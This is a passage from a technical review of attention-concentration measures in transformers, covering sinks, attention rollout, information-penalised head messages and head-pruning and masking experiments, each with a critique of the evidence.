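$$\lVert o\rVert^2 \approx s^2\lVert\tilde v_{\text{sink}}\rVert^2 + 2s(1-s)\gamma + (1-s)^2\kappa^2 .$$

The output is shortest at some sink weight *s* below 1, as they observed, but this is not evidence of opposition, because it would also happen with perpendicular vectors. For example, suppose κ = 1 and the sink vector has length 0.3. With a cosine of −0.2, the shortest output is 0.27, at *s* = 0.88. With perpendicular vectors, it is 0.29, at *s* = 0.92. The length is 0.30 in both cases when the sink takes all the attention, so opposition shortens the output only a little more.

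The first token's positive average contribution of 0.142 is compatible with cancellation, because a strong sink can determine the output's direction. If the sink adds −0.45 along some direction and the other tokens add 0.20, they partly cancel and the output is −0.25. As fractions of this output, the sink's contribution is 1.8 and that of the other tokens is −0.8.

A more direct test shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter, so the vector affects predictions. With the vector at zero, the short outputs of one example head all fell within the cone of directions that contains 90% of the other tokens' value vectors. This is largely expected, because any weighted average of vectors inside a narrow cone also lies inside it. Neither result isolates the effect of cancellation, since zeroing the vector also removes the part perpendicular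 to the others.

Fu and colleagues show where the vector matters by zeroing it either in every head or only in heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded 0.75.

| | Unchanged | Zeroed in strong-sink heads | Zeroed in all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, average of nine benchmarks | 70.4 | 70.4 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU (general knowledge) | 75.4 | 75.5 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, average of nine benchmarks | 66.9 | 67.1 | 65.9 |

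They call the loss from zeroing every head negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a 25-point fall on MMLU. The vector does seem unimportant in heads with very strong sinks. If cancellation matters, it is probably in heads with weaker sinks, where the first token could also serve another purpose.

### Different weights with the same output

Two attention rows can have different entropies and still produce the same output. If token C's value vector is the average of A's and B's, a head can give all its weight to C or half each to A and B. The output is identical, but the entropy is 0 in the first case and 0.69 nats in the second.

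Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that such alternatives always exist when the number of tokens exceeds the number of components in a head's value vectors by at least two, which in BERT means 66 tokens or more. They therefore split each row of weights into a part that affects the output, called effective attention, and a part that does not. The peak of attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers belonged to the part with no effect, consistent with the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found. Effective attention can include negative weights, so the usual entropy formula does not apply.

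### Mixing across layers

Everything so far concerns a single layer. Across layers, information also mixes between positions, as with the "a" that carried information about Zambia.

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT with sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens. For each position, they calculated how strongly a slight change to each input token would alter the vector there, and converted the results to shares. The median share of the position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. If every token contributed equally, each would have a share of about 1.7%. A token from another position had the largest share at 18% of positions in the sixth layer and at 30% in the last two layers.

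Although most of what influences a position's vector in the last layer comes from other tokens, a linear map could still identify the original token from 93% of these vectors. A map of attention in the later layers shows which positions a query attends to, but not which words the information originally came from.

Attention also mixes information between image patches. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) compared patch and CLS vectors before and after each operation in a layer, and found that attention made them markedly more similar. A heatmap drawn over the original picture doesn't show this mixing, because it places each weight at the patch's starting location.

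### Attention rollout, step by step

Attention rollout, which Im and colleagues used to rank patches, tries to trace attention back to the original inputs. It comes from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. If $A_\ell$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$ averaged over its heads, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual stream, the rollout matrix is

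$$R = \bar A_L\,\bar A_{L-1}\cdots\bar A_1 , \qquad \bar A_\ell = \tfrac12 A_\ell + \tfrac12 I .$$

This example uses the text "The dog barked" and a two-layer causal model in which both layers spread attention evenly over the available tokens. Each cell lists the weights on "The", "dog" and "barked" in order.

| Query | Attention | With the residual stream | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
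| dog | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.44, 0.56, 0 |
| barked | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |

The 0.32 from "barked" to "The" is the sum of three routes. "Barked" can read "The" in the second layer (0.17 × 1), read "dog" after "dog" has read "The" (0.17 × 0.25 = 0.04), or read "The" in the first layer and keep the information in the second (0.67 × 0.17 = 0.11).

Although attention is perfectly even in both layers, "The" ends up with a larger share than "dog". The gap grows with depth, and after 12 such layers "The" has 94% of the row for "barked". The entropy of that row is only 0.24 nats, or 1.3 effective inputs. The causal mask alone produces this apparent focus, because information can flow only from earlier tokens to later ones. Abnar and Zuidema, who used a model without a causal mask, warn that rollout favours early tokens in models with one unless researchers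 first correct for the number of tokens available.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the prediction changed. For the CLS token in the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. But the plain attention weights of the first layer, where little mixing has happened, already reached 0.69. In a larger model trained to classify sentiment, the correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for attention and 0.13 for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also criticizes their evaluation for using no benchmark in which input relevance is known independently of the model.

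### What rollout assumes

Rollout assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally, that averaging heads loses nothing important, and that value vectors, normalisation and feed-forward layers can be ignored. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) tested the equal split in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They extended their length-based measure to include the residual stream and layer normalisation, and calculated how much of each updated vector comes from other tokens. In BERT-base, rollout's assumption implies an average of 49% per layer, but the vector lengths gave 19%. The measured share ranged from 1% to 61%.

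If attention made up one fifth of each update in the example instead of half, "The" would have 61% of the row for "barked" after 12 layers rather than 94%.

Rollout also makes different queries look alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

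$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij}-R_{kj}| .$$

The coefficient is 1 when two rows share no inputs and 0 when all the rows are identical. When it is small, every row is close to the average row, which is the incoming attention calculated from the rollout matrix. In the three-word example, the coefficient falls from 0.83 after one layer to 0.06 after twelve.

In transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and other measurements, Biccari and colleagues found that the rows of the attention rollout matrix became more alike with depth. They point out that this convergence alone is not evidence of learning, because multiplying attention matrices tends to produce it. However, trained and untrained models converged on different profiles. Rollout's rankings of the variables agreed only weakly overall with rankings from a standard method for estimating each variable's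 effect on the prediction.

Ma and colleagues' proof that patches drift towards the CLS token uses the same arithmetic, because their simplified layer is rollout's update without the factor of one half. If the CLS token attends only to itself and at least 10% of every patch's attention goes to CLS in every layer, at least 71% of each patch's rollout weight is on CLS after 24 layers.

Attention sinks can dominate rollout in the same way. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) computed rollout for three BERT-style models and three causal ones. The weight was concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, and the maps for different sentences were hard to tell apart. Low entropy in a rollout map is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on few inputs.

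### Charging for messages between patches

Another approach is to train a model so that the amount of information each head passes on can be measured. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, did this with a small vision transformer of 12 layers with three heads each. Before a head's output reaches a patch's residual stream, a small network turns it into a normal distribution for each of several components, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model samples from each distribution, and a second network converts the samples into an update for the patch.

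The cost of a message is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a fixed standard normal distribution. For one component,

$$\text{cost} = \tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big)\ \text{nats}.$$

If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the message is pure noise and its penalty is zero. Shifting the mean to 1 raises the penalty to 0.5 nats. The training loss is the usual classification error plus β times the total penalty over all heads and patches, so a higher β penalizes communication more heavily. The average penalty is an upper limit on the information a message carries about the head's original output.

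On photographs in 100 classes, a model without attention, which processed each patch separately and averaged the results, reached 69.2% accuracy, while an ordinary vision transformer reached 78.2%. Using about one nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points over the model without attention, and using one nat per patch raised it by about 2 more.

| Price β | Heads that send messages, out of 36 |
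|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 36 |

At the highest penalty, the one active head sent most patches the same message, and 99% of the messages measured less than 0.5 nats. The head seemed to mark patches that belong to a repeated pattern. To test this, Murphy pasted copies of a patch elsewhere in the same image. The head's message shifted further as the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64. Models trained from two other random seeds also had a head that responded to repetition. At β = 4, one head responded to the copies in the same way, while another showed no consistent effect.

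These values are in nats, like attention entropy, but they measure how much of what a head reads reaches the receiving patch. Entropy measures how widely the head spreads its attention, so it is low when the head reads from few places. A head can put all its attention on one patch and send no information, or attend evenly to the whole image and send a lot.

The penalty does not completely isolate communication between patches, because a patch can attend to itself, and part of the penalty may be for information it already had. The penalty also doesn't show whether later layers use the information passed between patches. The method can't measure an ordinary model that is already trained, because the penalty shapes what the heads learn. Murphy trained a separate model for each penalty strength, for 1,000 passes through the data.

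## What happens when concentration measures are tested

A concentration measure can predict how a model behaves without explaining why. For example, the questions a model gets wrong might have higher attention entropy only because they are longer. To test whether concentration itself matters, researchers have to change the attention weights or switch off heads, then compare the effect with that of an equally large change chosen some other way. Many published tests lack that comparison.

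### Changing attention without changing the prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started the best-known dispute over attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often disagreed with gradient-based estimates of which words mattered, and that very different weights could give almost the same prediction. Their models were simple recurrent networks with an attention mechanism, not transformers, as *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) points out.

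"Attention is Not Explanation" argues that if attention explained a prediction, moving it to very different words should change that prediction. The paper first tested this by shuffling the attention weights at random among the words. It then searched for rows of weights as far as possible from the original, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, that changed the output by at most a small amount ε. The search often found such rows.

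For example, suppose the vectors of two words score 0.9 and 0.8 for positive sentiment. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an output of 0.89, and swapping them gives 0.81, which is still clearly positive. Shuffling the weights doesn't change any concentration measure, so it tests only whether it matters which words receive attention.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that the search set each weight without regard to the parameters that compute it, so a trained model might never produce the resulting rows. They therefore trained whole networks to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), these networks did learn different attention, but it was closer to the original than the rows Jain and Wallace had found. The new weights also seemed to carry less information,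 because they were less useful than the original weights when Wiegreffe and Pinter used them to average the word vectors in a simpler network.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks with the attention fixed at an even spread. On some datasets, these did about as well as networks that learned their attention. They set those datasets aside because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They concluded that attention is not the one true explanation of a prediction, but that the experiments had not ruled it out as an explanation.

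Later work suggests that the answer depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the adversarial training to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another. It could not get clearly different attention, though this doesn't prove that no alternative exists. Alternatives may be easier to find in classification because many words in a review can reveal its sentiment.

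*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trained models to keep attention away from chosen words, and people found the resulting attention maps believable. The paper also describes an experiment, closer to a test of top-*k* share, in which Serrano and Smith set the largest attention weights to zero. They often had to remove a great many before the prediction changed.

The general point also holds for transformers, since Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention rows can give a head the same output, but the size of the effect in recurrent networks does not transfer. In a recurrent network, each word's vector already contains information from its neighbours before attention, so moving attention to a nearby word may change little. In a transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention, but other heads and layers may compensate for a change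 in one head.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to any transformer experiment that overwrites attention weights, because the queries and keys might never produce the new weights. A fairer test would change the queries and keys, on a task that the model can't do with uniform attention. It would also compare the change in attention with the normal variation between training runs.

### Removing concentrated heads

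Voita and colleagues removed heads from translation models by multiplying each head's output by a gate and penalising the number of open gates during training. On English–Russian translation, they closed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Heads with recognisable linguistic roles were removed last, and these tended to have high peak weights.

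The gates, not the peak weights, determined which heads were closed, so the experiment shows only that the heads left open often had high peak weights. A head's role could explain both its peak weight and its importance. A head that links a verb to its object has to put most of its attention on one word, which gives it a high peak weight, and it may be important because translation needs that link. Removing heads by peak weight alone and comparing the result with random removal would show how well the measure identifies important heads without the gates.

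*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers one possible reason why so many heads can be removed from models. It analyses a simplified task in which each sequence has one relevant token. Softmax heads that don't focus on that token must still attend to irrelevant ones. With *H* heads and *F* hidden features to detect, about *H* − *F* heads can be removed with little loss, so a model with eight heads and three features could do without about five. In such a model, a head's attention weights alone may not show whether the head is useful.

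Choi and colleagues tested entropy as a rule for pruning attention heads in BERT-base. They removed the heads with the lowest entropy first and compared this with removing heads at random, by a gradient-based estimate of importance, and by a combined score. The table gives the average score on eight language tasks, which was 86.8 before pruning.

| Heads removed | Random | Lowest entropy first | Lowest importance first | Lowest combined score first |
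|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.7 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| 30% | 79.6 | 73.6 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| 50% | 69.8 | 66.4 | 79.5 | 81.4 |

Removing the most concentrated 30% or 50% of heads did more damage than removing the same number at random, so concentrated heads seem to matter more than average in BERT. At 10%, removing the most concentrated heads did slightly less damage than random removal, perhaps because the heads with the very lowest entropies attend almost entirely to [SEP]. The table doesn't include results for removing the highest-entropy heads first, which would complete the comparison.

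The importance estimate is the average size of the change in loss when a head's output shrinks slightly. The combined score is

$$\alpha\,\widehat{I}_h + (1-\alpha)\,(1-\widehat{H}_h),$$

where $\widehat I_h$ and $\widehat H_h$ are the head's importance and entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across heads. With α = 0.5, a head with importance 0.2 and entropy 0.1 scores 0.55, while one with importance 0.6 and entropy 0.9 scores 0.35. The first head survives longer although its estimated importance is lower.

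Choi and colleagues tune α for each task and pruning rate. As α approaches 1, the combined score becomes the importance score, so tuning alone could produce small gains such as the 0.7 points at 30%. Tuning is a less likely explanation for their results on a large vision transformer. With 20% of its heads removed, the model's accuracy on ImageNet was 80.2% using the combined score and 44.8% using importance alone. At 10%, however, the combined score was slightly worse, at 84.4% against 86.4%.

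Entropy might help because it spreads the removals across layers, regardless of what each head attends to. In BERT, the importance score alone removed heads mainly from the lower layers, while the combined score removed them from throughout the network. Removing the same number of heads from every layer would test this explanation, as would replacing entropy with a random number and tuning α in the same way.

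### Heads that a model can do without

Low entropy can also be a sign that a head is idle. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve scores for finding idle heads in 14 language models. Six are basic: attention to the first token, average entropy, the length of the first token's value vector, the average length of all value vectors, the length of the head's output at the last token, and the average length of its output. The other six divide each of these by its average for the layer.

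For every input, they set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also zeroed heads at random for comparison. The table shows the largest percentage of heads that could be zeroed with each approach while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

| Model | Attention to first token | Best of the other eleven scores |
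|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The comparison favours the right-hand column, because that column shows the best of eleven scores for each model. But one score, output length relative to the layer average, was the best of all twelve in 8 of the 14 models. Entropy was not the best in any of them.

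The thresholds help explain the poor result in OLMo. To select 15% of heads on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to count as idle any head that gave the first token more than 7.7% of its attention. Such a head can still put over 90% of its attention elsewhere, so there is little reason to expect it to be idle. On another test, PIQA, selecting the same percentage of heads required a threshold of 26.5%. The thresholds for relative output length varied much less, from 0.435 to 0.473 across three tests.

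Output length has an obvious advantage over attention to a sink, because deleting a short vector changes the residual stream less than deleting a long one. Output length measures part of how a head affects the model, whereas attention to a sink is only one possible cause of a short output. The result still isn't guaranteed, because later layers could amplify a small change.

These findings don't contradict the BERT results, because both studies include the sink when calculating entropy, which can make an idle head look focused. To test concentration itself, researchers could compare heads whose output vectors have the same norm but whose content entropy differs. They could also replace a head's output with its average instead of zero, because the model may depend on a head that always adds the same vector, even though that vector carries no information about the text.

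### Keeping only the most concentrated heads

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, did the opposite and kept only the heads with the lowest entropy. They studied three hybrid models, which alternate attention layers with state-space layers that summarise the text in a running state. The models had to find a fact, the "needle", in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text.

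All three models failed completely without attention. In Jamba, the largest, keeping only the five most concentrated of the 32 heads in each attention layer preserved near-perfect retrieval, although the paper is inconsistent about the point of collapse, placing it between four and six heads. Accuracy on MMLU fell by about 6 points with five heads and by about 42 with none. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, the model lost 9.1 points with five heads but only 6.6 with none, so the most concentrated heads were a poor choice for those tasks.

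The experiment shows that a few heads are enough for retrieval, but not that low entropy is a good way to find them. Five random heads per layer might also have worked, and so might the five with the highest entropy. Michalak and Abreu also reselect heads as the model runs, so a head's low entropy may result from retrieving the needle.

In a second experiment, Michalak and Abreu changed how attention was spread over the needle in RecurrentGemma-2B, without changing which tokens received it. The unmodified model retrieved the needle with 50.3% accuracy. Zeroing attention to all tokens outside the needle while the model wrote its answer raised accuracy to 85.7%. They then gave every needle token the average of the needle's weights, which kept the total the same but spread it evenly. Accuracy fell to 3.7%, the same as when the model could not attend to the needle.

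This is unusually direct evidence that how attention is divided matters, but concentration may not be the reason. To copy a fact, the model has to read its tokens in the right order, and uniform weights don't indicate which token comes next. Shuffling the needle's weights would change their positions but not their concentration. If accuracy also collapsed after shuffling, concentration alone would not be enough, and the model would need the weight on the right token.

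### Removing heads with similar attention

Papamichalis and Ruane tested whether a head is dispensable when another head has nearly the same attention. This tests similarity rather than concentration, but it shows how much a sink can affect a decision based on attention weights. They measured each head's distance to the most similar other head, then removed the 20% of heads with the smallest distances. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

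| Model | Before removal | Jensen–Shannon, with sink | Jensen–Shannon, without sink | Log-ratio, without sink | Two random removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 2,094 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 187, 296 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.1 | 311 | 25.3 | 40.2 | 39, 309 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 112 | 28.1 | 30.3 | 30, 35 |
| GPT-2 | 43.5 | 74.5 | 106 | 105 | 314, 171 |
| Pythia-160M | 131 | 142 | 737 | 722 | 312, 282 |
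| Pythia-1.4B | 20.4 | 33.4 | 593 | 378 | 54, 47 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, removing heads in the order given by a concentration measure that included the sink raised perplexity to about 2,094, compared with 64 to 71 when the measure excluded it. Papamichalis and Ruane suggest that strong sinks make all the heads look alike, so the order of removal means little. This can't be the full explanation, because a meaningless order should do about as much damage as random removal, and random removal did far less. The measure that included the sink must have selected heads that were especially important to the model's performance.

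Part of the damage may come from removing both heads of a similar pair, which leaves no head to do what both did. Papamichalis and Ruane therefore tried a version that compares heads only within a layer and keeps one of each pair. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity fell to 617 for Jensen–Shannon with the sink and to 45 for the log-ratio distance. But it rose from 70.5 to 2,642 for Jensen–Shannon without the sink, so excluding the sink does not guarantee safe pruning.

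The opposite choice worked better in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, most of which have weaker sinks. Average sink weight doesn't fully explain the pattern, since GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B both average 0.68 but different measures work better in them. The variation in sink weight between heads correctly separated the nine language models by which measure worked better. When Papamichalis and Ruane fixed this rule in advance and applied it to three new models, it was right about one, wrong about another and gave no prediction for the other.

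Random removal also beat removal based on the log-ratio distance without the same-layer restriction in 15 of 30 combinations of model and pruning rate. With only two random draws per model, it is hard to tell how unusual any one result is. Removing a head also removes its value vectors, which can differ between heads even when their attention is identical. A more direct test of redundancy would give one head the attention weights of its nearest neighbour and leave its value vectors unchanged. If the model still worked, the two attention patterns would be interchangeable.

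### Entropy as a sign of wrong answers

Ostmeier and colleagues use entropy to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. They calculate the order-2 entropy of every attention head, average it over the tokens of the question or the answer, and train a logistic regression on the results. They test this on five Qwen3 and Llama models with general-knowledge, multi-step and medical questions, using 50,000 training examples from each dataset.

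The metric is AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The strongest baseline, Lookback Lens, uses the ratio of attention on the context to attention on newly generated text. The other baselines include the probability of the answer's tokens, the model's stated confidence and a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors.

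| Test | Head entropy | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as in training | 0.88 | 0.86 (Lookback Lens) |
| Different datasets | 0.76 | 0.70 (Lookback Lens) |
| Question tokens only | 0.74 | 0.63 (internal vectors) |

On average, entropy's advantage was larger on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones, and largest when the classifier used only the question tokens. But results varied by model. On unfamiliar datasets, head entropy scored about 0.80 for the Qwen models but only 0.68 for the two Llama models. On familiar datasets, it did no better than Lookback Lens for Llama.

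The classifier learns a separate coefficient for each head, so high entropy can count in favour of a correct answer in one head and against it in another. A high score therefore doesn't mean that spread-out attention signals an error. Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain the difference. They propose that training tends to remove high-entropy patterns, so these patterns are more common when a model handles something it has not learned well. Entropy fell during the training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, as they expected, but this doesn't show that entropy affects the answers.

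The question-only result could also have a simpler explanation. Entropy depends on length, and longer questions may be harder. Entropy also reflects the sink, whose weight may vary with the type of question. A classifier trained on question length and topic would show how much of the 0.74 comes from these features. Researchers could test whether entropy affects the answers by sharpening or flattening attention in the heads with the largest coefficients. If the answers don't change, entropy could still be a useful warning sign without being a cause.

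### Entropy and the number of keys a task needs

*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) compares entropy with the results of an intervention that keeps only the *k* highest-scoring keys for each query. The paper measures how large *k* must be, as a percentage of the text, for Llama-3-8B to keep 95% of its normal performance on texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Task | Keys needed | Average entropy, nats | Effective number |
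|---|---|---|---|
| Find one fact | 0.001% | 1.93 | 6.9 |
| Track variables | 0.11% | 2.11 | 8.2 |
| Answer questions | 0.23% | 2.27 | 9.7 |
| Find several facts | 0.27% | 2.33 | 10.3 |
| Count words | 8.87% | 2.68 | 14.6 |

Entropy and the percentage of keys needed have a correlation of 0.85, based on only five task categories. Word counting is an outlier, needing over 30 times as many keys as any other task, but it does not create the relationship. The correlation rises to 0.999 when word counting is excluded, and all five tasks rank in the same order by entropy as by percentage of keys needed.

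Entropy is a much poorer guide to the actual number of keys needed. From the easiest task to the hardest, the effective number of inputs calculated from entropy roughly doubles, while the percentage of keys needed rises almost 9,000-fold. In a text of 128,000 tokens, finding a fact takes about one key and counting words takes about 11,000. One reason may be that average entropy includes many heads that play no part in the task.

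The 95% threshold is also noisy for long texts. With 131,072 tokens, the average score across all tasks was 75.2 for full attention, 73.6 with 128 keys, 63.6 with 512 and 58.5 with 8,192. These scores fall as more keys are kept, although keeping more of the highest-scoring keys should not normally make a model worse.

The intervention shows that models can do without most of the low-weight keys on these tasks. The tasks also differ in format and difficulty, so the result does not establish that entropy determines how many keys a model needs. A better test would use one task, such as finding facts, and vary only the number of relevant facts in texts of the same length. Entropy would be more useful in practice if it also predicted how many keys each question requires.

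### Masking sinks in image generators

In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) tested whether the tokens that receive the most attention are necessary for generating images. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many steps, guided by a written prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text tokens and image patches attend to one another without a causal mask.

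Wu and Summa defined a sink as the token with the highest incoming attention in a given head at a given step, because the sinks in this model change between heads and steps and almost never include the first token. In layer 12, the top token received 9.5% of the attention on average. In a sample of 48,000 sinks, all but one were text tokens. Most of the queries come from image patches, which helps explain why text tokens rank highly on this measure.

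Subtracting 10,000 from a sink's scores before the softmax removed the sink by reducing its weight to almost zero. Images were generated for 553 prompts with and without this change, using the same random noise each time. Masking the top token in layer 12 changed the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, by −0.0005, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0017 to 0.0007. Scores from a model that predicts human preferences also did not change significantly. Tests on 100 prompts with an earlier model, SDXL, gave similar CLIP results.

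The images themselves changed. Wu and Summa masked the same tokens in every head for 64 prompts and measured the visual difference with LPIPS, which is 0 for identical images.

| Tokens masked | Sinks | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.436 | 0.104 |

Incoming attention predicted how much the picture would change, but not whether it would still match the prompt. When more tokens were masked, the result also depended on the quality measure. Masking 10 sinks lowered the preference score by 0.005 more than masking random tokens did, and masking 50 lowered it by 0.020 more, while the CLIP score stayed stable.

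Wu and Summa limit their conclusion to these automated scores, which could miss errors such as a wrong number of objects. Their result doesn't contradict the evidence that language models rely on sinks, because the two kinds of model use attention differently and the experiment did not test what sinks do during training. If the random tokens used as a control came from the whole sequence, most were probably image patches, which would make them a poor comparison for the sinks, nearly all of which were text. Masking other text tokens from the same prompt would show whether masking sinks changes the image more because sinks receive a lot of attention or because it removes part of the text.
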